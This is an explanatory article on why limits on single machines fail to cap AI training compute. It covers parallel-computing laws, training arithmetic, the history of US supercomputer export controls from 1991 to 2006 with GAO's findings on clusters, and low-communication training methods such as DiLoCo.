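# Distributed computing and the difficulty of banning the aggregation of many machines into one training system

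## How many computers do the work of one

Distributed computing uses several computers, joined by a network, for a single task. A node is a self-contained unit in the network, and may be a home PC or a whole data center. A cluster is a set of nodes networked to work on one task, and its interconnect is the set of links that carry data between its chips and machines. Many clusters consist of commodity hardware, which is mass-produced equipment that anyone can buy.

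Governments care about clusters because advanced AI models take an enormous amount of computation to build, and computing hardware is one of the few ingredients of AI that officials can count. A limit on a single machine is easy to write into law, but its effect is much less clear when a buyer can connect a thousand permitted machines. The effect depends on how much of a large computer's work a thousand small ones can do, which depends on the task and how often the machines must exchange data.

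### Independent and dependent parts

Some work can be split among many computers with almost no loss of efficiency. Programmers call such tasks embarrassingly parallel. A parallel computing tutorial from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gives the example of calculating the energy of several thousand possible shapes of a molecule, then picking the shape with the lowest. Any computer can handle any shape, in any order, and send back a single number. Teaching slides from McMaster University use the example of switching every pixel in an image from black to white or the reverse. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins on home computers, built up its great computing power for this kind of work.

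The Fibonacci series (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) is at the other extreme. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so a second computer must wait for the first to finish. Yet LLNL points out that a different formula gives any number in the series without calculating the earlier ones. A better method removed the dependence, and something similar has happened in AI training.

Much practical work falls in between. In LLNL's example of an ecosystem model, each program calculates the population of one group of animals, whose growth depends on the neighboring groups. Each program computes one time step alone and sends its result to the neighboring programs, then all of them move on to the next step. The nodes spend part of their time waiting, and one slow node or link can hold up the rest.

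### Amdahl's law and its limits

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, made the classic argument against large groups of processors. He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs went to "data management housekeeping", which seemed to be sequential by nature. A dedicated machine might halve that share, but he thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Even then, the housekeeping alone would limit the system to five to seven times the speed of one processor, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

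Amdahl's paper contained no equations. The formula that now carries his name is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

where S is the speedup, p is the share of the original running time that many processors can divide among themselves, and N is the number of processors. If one processor needs a time of 1 for the whole job, the serial part still takes 1 − p after the others join, while the divisible part shrinks to p/N.

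If 95 percent of a job can be divided among 100 processors, the serial 5 percent takes 0.05 of the single-processor time and the divisible part takes 0.95/100 = 0.0095, for a total of 0.0595. The speedup is 1/0.0595, or about 17. A thousand processors raise it only to 19.6, and no number of processors can bring it to 20, because adding processors doesn't shorten the serial part.

Joining machines also looked uneconomical in 1967. Amdahl cited data in which doubling the hardware in a single system quadrupled its performance, whereas two processors sharing a memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware and gave about 1.8 times the performance. On those figures, anyone who wanted computing power would buy the biggest single machine available, so a limit on single machines would have been a fairly good limit on computing power. The economics have since reversed, and LLNL now lists cost as an advantage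 of networked machines because they can use off-the-shelf processors and networking.

Amdahl's limit is also less strict than it appears. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported results from a 1,024-processor machine at Sandia National Laboratories. Three scientific programs, with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent, ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast as on one processor. The formula above would have allowed a speedup of only about 110 to 200 for a job of fixed size.

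People with a bigger machine usually run a bigger job, with a finer grid or more time steps, in about the same time, rather than the same job faster. The divisible part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial part, such as loading the program, stays roughly the same. Gustafson therefore measured the serial share s on the parallel machine and asked how long a single processor would need for the enlarged job. For N processors, the resulting "scaled speedup" is N + (1 − N) × s. With 100 processors and a serial share of 5 percent, this is about 95, compared with 17 under Amdahl's formula.

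Both formulas are correct. Amdahl's applies when the goal is to get a fixed result sooner, and Gustafson's applies when the goal is to get the largest result possible in a given period. Gustafson's has mostly been the relevant one for AI developers, since they use extra hardware to train larger models on more data.

### What happens when a model is trained

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, start out random, and training adjusts them. To train a language model, a program takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. It measures how wrong the predictions were, then works backward through the chain to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The resulting list, with one number for each parameter, is called the gradient.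 The program uses it to move all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error, which completes one update, and goes on to the next batch.

The amount of arithmetic follows from this procedure. Engineers count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second, measures the speed of a machine. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the usual estimate. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition on the way forward, which makes 2 FLOP. The way back costs twice as much, because the program must calculate both the change to the parameter and the signal that it passes to earlier layers of the network. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or

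C = 6ND

for a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had already given the same figure of 6N operations per token. The estimate leaves out part of the cost of relating tokens to one another, which is small unless the texts are very long.

Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) allows a rough check of the formula. For a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Meta's experiments suggested training a model with 402 billion parameters on 16.55 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for those numbers, about 5 percent too high.

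The formula needs an adjustment for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this Chinese model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. N is therefore 37 billion, and with 14.8 trillion tokens the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training still updates all 671 billion parameters, however, so the gradient has 671 billion entries. Such a model needs little computation relative to the amount of data its nodes must exchange, which is a disadvantage on a slow network.

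### Two ways to divide the training

Each training update starts from the parameters the previous one produced, so updates must run in order. The work within an update can be divided among many computers, and engineers do this in two main ways.

In data parallelism, every node holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. The nodes then average their gradients and all apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch, because the gradient of an average error is the average of the gradients. Each update requires one large exchange of data between the nodes.

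Data parallelism requires the whole model to fit on each node and each batch to contain at least one example per node. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) illustrates the second limit with GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Its batch held 1,536 text sequences, so data parallelism alone could have used at most 1,536 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI arithmetic), but training the model in a reasonable time took roughly 10,000.

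Model parallelism splits the model itself, so that each node holds and computes only a part. The whole model no longer has to fit in one node's memory, but the nodes must exchange data far more often than if each held a full copy. Pipeline parallelism gives each node a few consecutive layers of the network, and the nodes pass intermediate results along as on an assembly line. Tensor parallelism splits the individual multiplications within a layer, so the nodes must combine partial results at every layer, for every portion of the batch, before the next calculation can start.

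Large training runs combine these methods. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Each GPU Meta used holds only 80 gigabytes. Meta split each layer across 8 GPUs and the sequence of layers across 16 stages, so one copy of the model occupied 128 GPUs. It ran 128 copies side by side, using 16,384 GPUs in total.

### Every large model already runs on thousands of chips

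Joining chips together is routine in AI. Kryś, Sharma and Egan observe in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that every training run of a leading language model is now spread over many GPUs. These runs differ in how far apart the chips are and how well the network connects them.

On good networks the losses are small. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, trained a two-trillion-parameter model at the chipmaker Nvidia on up to 12,288 GPUs. When they went from 4,096 GPUs to 12,288 and enlarged the batch in proportion, each GPU kept 98.2 percent of its speed. When they doubled the number of GPUs from 6,144 and held the batch fixed, each kept 91.7 percent. This gap is what one would expect from Gustafson's argument. These are a hardware maker's results on its newest equipment, and others do somewhat worse. *An Engineering Journey Training Large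 Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports about 80 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model on 4,096 GPUs of the Alps supercomputer, and attributes the loss more to communication than to arithmetic speed.

Larger clusters also fail more often, because they have more parts that can break. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on a cluster that fills several buildings. With 100,000 GPUs, something fails about every 18 minutes. In ordinary training, one failure stops everything and a restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44 percent. Meta's engineers raised this to 80 percent by letting the healthy copies of the model continue while the broken one recovers.

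Distance also shaped the layout of Meta's cluster. Latency, the delay before data sent over a link arrives, is 30 times as long between GPUs in different buildings as between GPUs in the same rack. The engineers therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building, where its parts could exchange results constantly, and sent only the gradients between buildings. Delay matters less in data parallelism because the exchanges are few and large. The main constraint on such exchanges is bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and a home connection has far less of it than the links between Meta's buildings.

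### The 5,000-year example

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* in December 2025. The paper calculates in four steps what would happen if home computers trained a model like DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism.

1. DeepSeek's batches held 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens. Dividing the 14.8 trillion training tokens by 63 million gives about 235,000 updates.
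2. The gradient has 671 billion entries. At 32 bits each, it comes to 21.5 trillion bits.
3. Each node must both send and receive about that much in every update, so the traffic doubles to 43 trillion bits, or 5.4 terabytes.
4. A typical home connection uploads 60 million bits per second (60 Mbps). At that speed, 43 trillion bits take about 8 days.

At 8 days per update, training with 235,000 updates takes about 5,000 years. DeepSeek needed less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, or roughly 20 seconds per update, including the time spent on arithmetic.

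More volunteers would not help. Extra nodes shorten the arithmetic, but every node must still send and receive the full gradient over its own connection. This exchange limits the speedup as the serial part does in Amdahl's formula, and here it takes up nearly all of the time. The table compares how long the 5.4 terabytes of one update would take to transfer over different links.

| Link | Bandwidth | Time for 5.4 terabytes | Source of the bandwidth figure |
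|---|---|---|---|
| Between GPUs in one tightly connected group of 72 | 900 gigabytes/s | 6 seconds | Fan and colleagues |
| Between such groups | 100 gigabytes/s | 54 seconds | Fan and colleagues |
| Between GPUs in Meta's Llama 3 cluster | 50 gigabytes/s | under 2 minutes | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Home upload | 0.0075 gigabytes/s | 8 days | Epoch AI |

The gap is wider than the table shows, because in a cluster thousands of links each carry a piece of the gradient at the same time. Clusters also compute while the data travels, so much of the exchange adds no time. This overlap helps little when the exchange takes 8 days and the computing takes seconds.

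Model parallelism, at least in its usual form, also works poorly over home internet connections. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the data that one pipeline stage passes to the next at hundreds of megabits for each small portion of a batch. A home connection would need several seconds for each transfer, and one update requires many transfers. Latency adds further delay, at tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet compared with a few millionths of a second in a data center. However, as a model gets wider, the data passed between stages grows in proportion to the width, while the arithmetic within each stage grows with the square of the width. Epoch AI notes that larger models therefore lose relatively less time to communication when split this way.

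The 5,000-year figure is calculated correctly, but it applies only to a method in which the nodes exchange the entire gradient, at full precision, after every update. Halving the precision would halve the time. If the nodes exchange results only once every few hundred updates, as methods such as DiLoCo allow, the time falls from centuries to years. The example is best read as a measure of how much communication engineers would have to eliminate. Epoch AI itself concludes that training at the largest scale over the internet is probably technically feasible, but doubts that anyone will gather enough computers for it this decade.

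Two arrangements fall between the single data center and the home network. In multi-site training, one organization trains one model across distant data centers. In decentralized training, many independent contributors train one model together over the internet. Kryś and colleagues (who call the first "distributed" training) urge policymakers to distinguish between the two. The techniques overlap, but multi-site training has an identifiable company in charge, while decentralized training may have nobody a regulator could order to stop.

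### Device, cluster and run

A law can limit computing power at three levels. A device rule applies to a single machine or chip, for example by requiring a license to export any processor above a certain speed. A cluster rule applies to the combined power of a connected group of machines. A run rule applies to the total computation used to train a model, the C in C = 6ND, wherever it takes place.

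A rule that covers clusters must define "connected". Bandwidth is the obvious test, since machines on slow links could not train a large model by the ordinary method, but new training methods can make such a test obsolete. A rule that covers training runs avoids this problem, but outsiders cannot determine a run's total compute, C, by inspecting the hardware. Kryś and colleagues describe how a developer might divide a run among several cloud providers so that no part crosses a reporting threshold, a practice called compute structuring. Data parallelism suits this practice because each provider would see only one copy of the model in training.

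A device rule limits the speed of each device but not the total power of a cluster, which is the number of devices times the speed of each times the fraction of that speed that remains once they are connected. The rule can still matter a good deal, because spreading the computation out does not reduce how much of it a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful for that reason.

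Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Each of Meta's GPUs did about 400 trillion useful operations per second, so a single GPU would have needed some 3,000 years, while 16,384 of them needed about 67 days. If a law had capped every chip at a tenth of that speed, Meta would have needed around 164,000 chips to keep the same schedule, and more in practice, because a larger cluster loses more time to communication and failures. The chips, cabling and electricity would have cost a great deal, but every chip would have been legal.

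## US export controls on single supercomputers, 1991 to 2006

For about 15 years the United States restricted computer exports based on the speed of each machine, an approach it revived for AI chips in 2022. Manufacturers calculated a speed rating for each model, and exporters needed a government license to sell the faster ones to certain countries. The United States wanted to preserve a military advantage, since fast computers help engineers simulate nuclear explosions and design submarines and aircraft, and help intelligence agencies break codes. But during those years researchers learned to build supercomputers out of ordinary PCs, which exporters could sell almost anywhere without a license.

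### How the licensing worked

The Department of Commerce began using the rating in 1991, measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers calculated it from a processor's design, without having to run a program on the machine. They took the processor's fastest rate of arithmetic and adjusted it for the length of the numbers. An operation on 32-bit numbers counted for two-thirds as much as one on 64-bit numbers.

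A machine with several processors had a combined rating, called composite theoretical performance (CTP):

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

Here TP is the rating of each processor, starting with the fastest, and each C is a discount for the speed lost when processors work together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce Department's export-control office, set out the discounts in a later rule. For processors with separate memories and fast links, the 2nd to 32nd counted at 75 percent of their own rating, the 33rd to 64th at 60 percent, the 65th to 256th at 45 percent, and any others at 30 percent. A machine with 256 identical processors was therefore rated at about 130 times a single processor. Slow links could lower the rating further.

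So the officials who wrote the formula knew that joined processors lose speed. But the rule required the calculation only for processors designed to work together, in hardware made for the purpose. It did not cover a customer who bought PCs one at a time and wired them together afterward.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no license for tier 1, which consisted mainly of Western Europe and Japan. For tier 2, which covered much of Asia, Africa and Latin America, they needed a license for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held 50 countries that worried officials more, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and its limit depended on whether the buyer was military or civilian. Tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, could get almost no fast computers.

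In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a study for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) traced how the thresholds changed. The table gives the general limit for the first two dates and the tier 3 limit after that.

| Date | Exporters needed a license above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers |
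| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in a decade because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1996 rule, exporting many of them to a civilian buyer in China would have required a license.

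Officials set each new limit according to what the industry was about to sell. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, explains the increase of August 2000. The White House expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. It thought nobody could control machines that common, so it set the limit just above them, at 28,000 MTOPS.

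A 1997 defense law required the president to justify every increase in the limit to Congress and to list the military uses of the computers that would become free to export. GAO found the justifications inadequate. The president's August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The limit tracked the market and had little to do with the computing speed any particular weapon required, which was often modest. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat an anecdote that the designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, had used a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS.

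Enforcement was also patchy. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules, and Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing center only after two years of negotiations. By January 2002, American officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections of computers already shipped to China. Better enforcement could have reduced such evasion, but it could not have stopped people from building clusters, because the parts were legal.

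### Supercomputers built from PCs

In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, built a cluster called Beowulf. It linked 16 ordinary PCs over Ethernet, the kind of network that offices use, and ran free software, including the Linux operating system. Other groups copied the design, and "Beowulf" became a general name for a supercomputer made of PCs.

Before Beowulf, which used mass-market PCs, clusters had already been built from more expensive machines. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) described a set of IBM workstations that had replaced a Cray supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. The workstations and network boards were IBM's own products, which made them the easiest parts of the cluster to control, but nearly 100,000 of the workstations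 were already in use around the world. Parallel Virtual Machine, one of the programs that could spread a single job across such machines, was in the public domain.

By the end of the 1990s, people in the countries the controls targeted were building clusters too. A US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported in 1999 that buyers in China were combining lower-end machines to gain speed. It proposed a law requiring computers to be tested before export for their potential use in clusters.

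GAO's 2000 report includes a photograph of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a tier 3 country. The photograph is evidence that Indian scientists could assemble a cluster, but GAO gave no speed for it, so it is unclear whether it exceeded the American limit. A second Indian facility was advertising its own design for clusters of workstations with commercially available interconnects. The Commerce Department had already listed that facility as a buyer that might divert American goods to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or to missiles. Officials at Los Alamos, another of the weapons laboratories, told GAO that people all over the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters. Los Alamos staff were in contact with some of these people because they were working on the same kinds of technical problem.

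### The GAO report of December 2000

The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO whether the licensing system still protected national security. From February to November 2000, GAO staff read technical studies by government and industry, including assessments by the Livermore and Sandia laboratories. They interviewed officials at four departments, the CIA and all three weapons laboratories. They also interviewed four computer manufacturers (Compaq, Hewlett Packard, IBM and Sun) and the scientist who ran the Top 500, a list of the world's fastest computers, and attended meetings of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee, whose members came from industry and government.

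GAO's main finding was that the control system was ineffective because it covered individual machines, while a country could link many uncontrolled ones to exceed the limit. GAO ran no tests of its own and relied on the judgments of experts, some of whom worked for companies that wanted to sell more computers abroad. But the finding did not depend on those companies alone. The advisory committee had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters from readily available parts that performed at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. Livermore confirmed this in February 2000, and its analysts wrote that to ignore clustering "leads to a false sense of security". The limit for tier 3 was 28,000 MTOPS, even after the increase that August.

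Livermore also estimated that a cluster of commercial parts performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers sold as complete systems. It estimated that the equipment and work needed to turn the computers into a cluster added 10 to 30 percent to their price.

The comparison of 70,000 with 28,000 is imprecise. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and 20 processors at 3,500 each add up to 70,000. GAO warned against multiplying ratings this way because it leaves out the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results. The official discounts reduced the total for 20 processors to about 53,000, but they were rough. Even for complete systems, experts from government, industry and academia found at a meeting in December 1997 that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

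Livermore's estimate of one-third suggests a bigger correction. If it applies to a cluster and a complete system with the same rating, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster performed like a complete system rated at about 23,000, which is below the 28,000 limit. GAO did not explain how the advisory committee arrived at 70,000, or whether Livermore compared machines of equal rating, so the cluster's equivalent rating could be above or below the limit.

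Even with this uncertainty, a buyer could get around the controls by adding more PCs. Eight processors rated at 3,500 MTOPS each add up to 28,000 MTOPS, the limit for a complete system. At one-third efficiency, a cluster would need 24 processors to match that system. The 16 extra processors would cost money, but each was legal to export. This assumes that efficiency stays at one-third as the cluster grows, which holds only for work that divides well among processors.

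### Twelve ideas for repair

GAO collected 12 proposals for fixing or replacing the system and recorded experts' comments on each, but did not judge which were feasible. The advisory committee had studied only three of them. GAO stated that none of those three would solve the problem of clusters, and that most of the others did not address it.

| Type | Idea | Effect on clusters | Experts' objections |
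|---|---|---|---|
| New rating for single machines | Count the processors | None | No more accurate than MTOPS, and no agreed definition of a processor |
| | Measure electrical power relative to speed and the size of the box | None | Equally fast machines could get different scores |
| | Use the results of a standard test program | None | Results vary with the operating system, and designers could work around the test |
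| | Tie the limit to sales of mass-produced chips | None | Unreliable sales data, and no connection to national security |
| | Tie the limit to a place on the Top 500 list | None | None recorded |
| | Rate each machine by the most processors it could hold | None | Buyers could still link machines after delivery |
| Acceptance of clusters | Raise the limit to the level that clusters reach | Ends controls that clusters already defeat | Hard to choose the level and apply it consistently |
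| | Control machines by the bandwidth between processor and memory | Targets machines that clusters cannot replace | None recorded; still under review |
| | Prepare military countermeasures | Assumes that rivals will have the computing power | None recorded |
| Control of other ingredients | Restrict application software | Could leave a cluster without useful programs | Owners already guarded sensitive programs, and the rest spread too easily |
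| | Restrict interconnect equipment | Could stop buyers from building clusters | Cheap, and available worldwide |
| Surveillance | Tag exported machines and monitor them remotely | No direct effect | Needed the buyer's cooperation, and could not show what a computer was working on |

Of the 12, only control of interconnect equipment would have directly restricted joining computers together. PCs cannot be joined into a cluster without switches and interface cards. The experts thought such a control would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. It could work only if all the equipment came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce American rules, but factories around the world already made it. Growing demand for clusters would make supply even harder to restrict. Industry representatives saw one exception at the high end of the market, where some products were proprietary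 and customers relied on the vendor for support.

Software was also hard to control. Anyone could download Linux, and Microsoft sold too many copies of Windows for export controls on it to be enforceable. Defense officials were looking at ways to make military programs run on only one type of machine, or destroy themselves if someone tampered with them. But those programs were already secret or under export control, so these measures would have strengthened existing restrictions without affecting clusters used for other purposes.

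Raising the limit to between 50,000 and 70,000 MTOPS would have matched the rule to what clusters could do, but it would not have denied computing power to anyone who could build a cluster. Livermore still saw an advantage in raising it, because the government would have to acknowledge how much computing power other countries could get and plan for it.

The bandwidth proposal covered machines that a cluster could not imitate. These were traditional supercomputers, such as those of Cray, NEC and Fujitsu, whose specialized processors exchange data with memory at very high speed. Industry experts estimated the whole market at about 300 machines a year. A rule for so few machines would be fairly easy to enforce, and the sellers would lose little business.

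GAO recommended that the Commerce Department convene a panel of experts to evaluate all the options and that the Defense Department determine what countermeasures the country needed. Both departments largely accepted the findings but rejected the recommendations, saying they were already studying the subject. GAO asked for documents describing those studies but received none.

### The case for the controls

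Members of the advisory committee and a defense official told GAO that clusters might be impractical for problems that do not split into parallel parts, and for battlefield uses that need an answer very quickly. In terms of Amdahl's law, these tasks have a large serial share, so adding processors speeds them up little. A limit on single machines can still restrict such tasks, because the buyer needs one fast machine and cannot substitute a hundred slow ones. It is unclear how many military tasks were of this kind. The president's report of August 2000 said that "some small number" of applications still needed traditional computers, but did not name them.

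Clusters were also harder to operate than to build, according to the Los Alamos officials. A busy computing center has to schedule hundreds of separate jobs and move data among the processors, local disks, networks and archives. Supercomputer makers supplied software that did this automatically, but operators of homemade clusters had to do it by hand. American laboratories preferred to pay a vendor. Livermore pointed out that India and China had plenty of skilled workers at low wages, so this burden was lightest in two of the countries that most concerned the United States.

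Goodman and colleagues had made the strongest argument of this type in 1994, in a paper by American and Russian specialists on which computing technologies governments could still control. They had already concluded that governments could no longer control most of the hardware. Manufacturers sold about 500,000 workstations a year, and no one could control the large secondhand market. Microprocessors were so small that a smuggler could carry hundreds in a suitcase. They recommended sharply reducing controls on any product that had sold 100,000 units or more, unless there was a compelling reason to keep them. They also considered disabling the links built into one type of processor, but judged it impractical.

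They thought source code was perhaps the most controllable part of a parallel computer. One of their examples was Intel's iPSC/860, which used commercial processors, ordinary memory chips and the same disks as most workstations. A determined buyer could have collected nearly all the parts, although the chips that carried messages between processors were Intel's own and hard to get. But Intel had spent hundreds of person-years and millions of dollars on the programs that managed the machine, and without them, they wrote, the hardware was "all but useless". For systems with hundreds or thousands of processors, they expected developing the software to be harder than building the machine. Manufacturers kept the source code secret, and without it nobody could easily adapt the programs to other hardware.

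For a few years this was a reasonable position, but free software weakened it. By February 2000, Livermore reported that the system software needed to turn a group of computers into a cluster was widely available. Programming a cluster was no different from programming most other commercial parallel computers, and universities everywhere taught the necessary concepts. Specialized applications, such as nuclear weapons codes, remained scarce, as did the test data that make them useful. Some experts still favored controlling software. In 2001 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, called existing software controls more reliable than MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

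GAO had been more confident in the controls two years earlier. In *Export Controls* (1998), it concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS without American permission. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the world market, and none reported losing a sale in tier 3 to a foreign competitor. Of the three Japanese companies that competed globally, two had sold nothing to those countries, and the third gave figures that GAO could not use. One German company had made a few sales.

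The computers that China, India and Russia built themselves seemed weak. China's two known series had started at about 2,500 MTOPS, and American officials had not confirmed a Chinese announcement of a 13,000 MTOPS model. Energy Department officials believed that India's Param computers reached about 2,000 MTOPS, but India had not let them run tests. One of these officials said that Russia had never built a computer that exceeded 2,000 MTOPS.

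The Commerce Department objected that GAO was using a Cold War test. It argued that counting foreign manufacturers made little sense when computers crossed borders easily and many applications ran well enough on machines that nobody could control. GAO replied that Commerce could not document its claims about how widely fast computers were available. GAO was right about the lack of evidence, but the dispute concerned finished machines, and a country that builds clusters needs only the parts. GAO's own findings indicated that countries were obtaining those parts, since the Chinese computers used American technology and the Indian ones used American microprocessors.

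### The dispute over 190,000 MTOPS

To support the increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, the White House told Congress that ten companies would soon be selling computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which would come close to that rating. GAO staff contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was making one. Others had no plans to, because the software and the demand did not exist. The prediction had come from industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study.

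The State Department conceded that the analysis had gaps but defended the conclusion that governments could no longer control fast computers. It said that clusters could handle the great majority of applications, though perhaps a little more slowly, and that only a few algorithms ran badly on them. It noted that Livermore and Los Alamos were themselves replacing central mainframes with networks of ordinary workstations. The department also said that some of the countries subject to the controls might be among the best at writing software for clusters.

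A Defense Department study of October 2001, however, had found that clusters did not match the overall performance of complete systems sold by American companies. It advised against using foreign clusters as a reason to lift controls on all classes of fast computers. Within the department, two offices, for science and technology and for technology security, believed that countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, which would make all the controls ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that those countries still faced serious obstacles.

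GAO now emphasized what the controls still accomplished. A cluster was slower and harder to run than a finished machine, and a higher limit let the same buyer avoid those drawbacks by ordering the finished machine. This is compatible with the 2000 finding, because the controls could make a given amount of computing power more expensive and less reliable even though they could not deny it to a country.

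The value of the controls depended on who would otherwise have bought the machines. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 license applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Because few buyers wanted such machines and nearly all who applied got them, the burden of clustering fell mainly on people who expected a refusal or preferred not to apply.

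### Adjusted Peak Performance

According to the follow-up record for GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a panel of government and industry experts met in the spring and summer of 2004 and agreed on a simpler measure called Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, adopted APP in December 2005, and the United States put it into force in April 2006. The follow-up record lists no action on countermeasures.

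The formula is

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

where R is the highest number of additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits that a processor can perform per second, and W is a weight. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. Unlike the old formula, this one gives the thousandth processor the same weight as the first.

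The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Divided by the weights, this was a peak speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second for a machine with ordinary processors, but only about 0.83 trillion for one with vector processors.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that MTOPS had treated cheap systems built from mass-market processors as equal to specially ordered supercomputers, which mattered more to national security. MTOPS also counted operations on short numbers, which overstated the cheap systems' scientific performance by as much as a factor of two. The weight of 0.3 was a rough estimate of how the two kinds of machine compared over a range of real applications.

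The bureau set the level at 0.75 partly because clusters of commodity hardware in China, then on the Top 500 list, had shown how much computing power was available there. The rule thus resembled two of the 12 ideas, because it raised the limit to what clusters could already reach and reserved the tightest control for machines that clusters could not easily replace. The bureau expected license applications for fast computers to fall by about 90 percent over the next six months, a drop of six applications.

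One clause of the rule covered electronic assemblies, such as processor boards, that were "specially designed or modified" to raise performance by combining processors, if the combination could exceed the limit. For example, if a manufacturer sold boards of 0.1 weighted teraflops each for a computer that held up to ten, the full computer would reach 1.0, above the limit, and an exporter would need a license even for a single board. If the largest model in the product family held only six boards, the total would be 0.6, below the limit, and the clause would not apply.

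Another clause covered equipment specially designed to connect computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second. It exempted passive equipment, connections inside a computer and "network access controllers", which included the interfaces for ordinary local networks. The clause was a limited form of the interconnect control that experts had told GAO was nearly impossible, and it was consistent with their view that only the high end of the market could be controlled.

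Under the notes to the formula, exporters had to add up processors that shared a memory and were specially designed to work together, or that ran together on specially designed hardware. They were not to calculate a combined figure for processors connected by local or wide area networks, or by any link implemented in software. A cluster of a thousand PCs on an office network therefore had no total to report, and each PC was far below the limit.

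## DiLoCo, a method for training over slow connections

The 2006 rule ignored computers joined by ordinary networks. That gap mattered little for training large AI models as long as nodes had to exchange a full gradient after every update, because an ordinary network took far too long to carry it. In November 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in which each node trains alone for hundreds of updates before exchanging any data. Much of the later work on this kind of low-communication training builds on DiLoCo. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were both trained over the internet using versions of it.

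DiLoCo greatly reduces communication between nodes but somewhat lowers the quality of the trained model. The loss grows as nodes are added, and researchers have measured it only for fairly small numbers of nodes.

### Local SGD

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Each update is

x ← x − η × g

where x is the list of parameters, g is the gradient for one batch of data, and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. In data parallelism, the nodes average their gradients before every step. In local SGD, each node takes its own steps on its own data:

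xᵢ ← xᵢ − η × gᵢ

After every H steps, all m nodes replace their parameters with the average, (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₘ) / m, and continue training from there. If H is 1, this is the same as data parallelism. If H equals the number of steps in the whole run, the nodes average only once, at the end.

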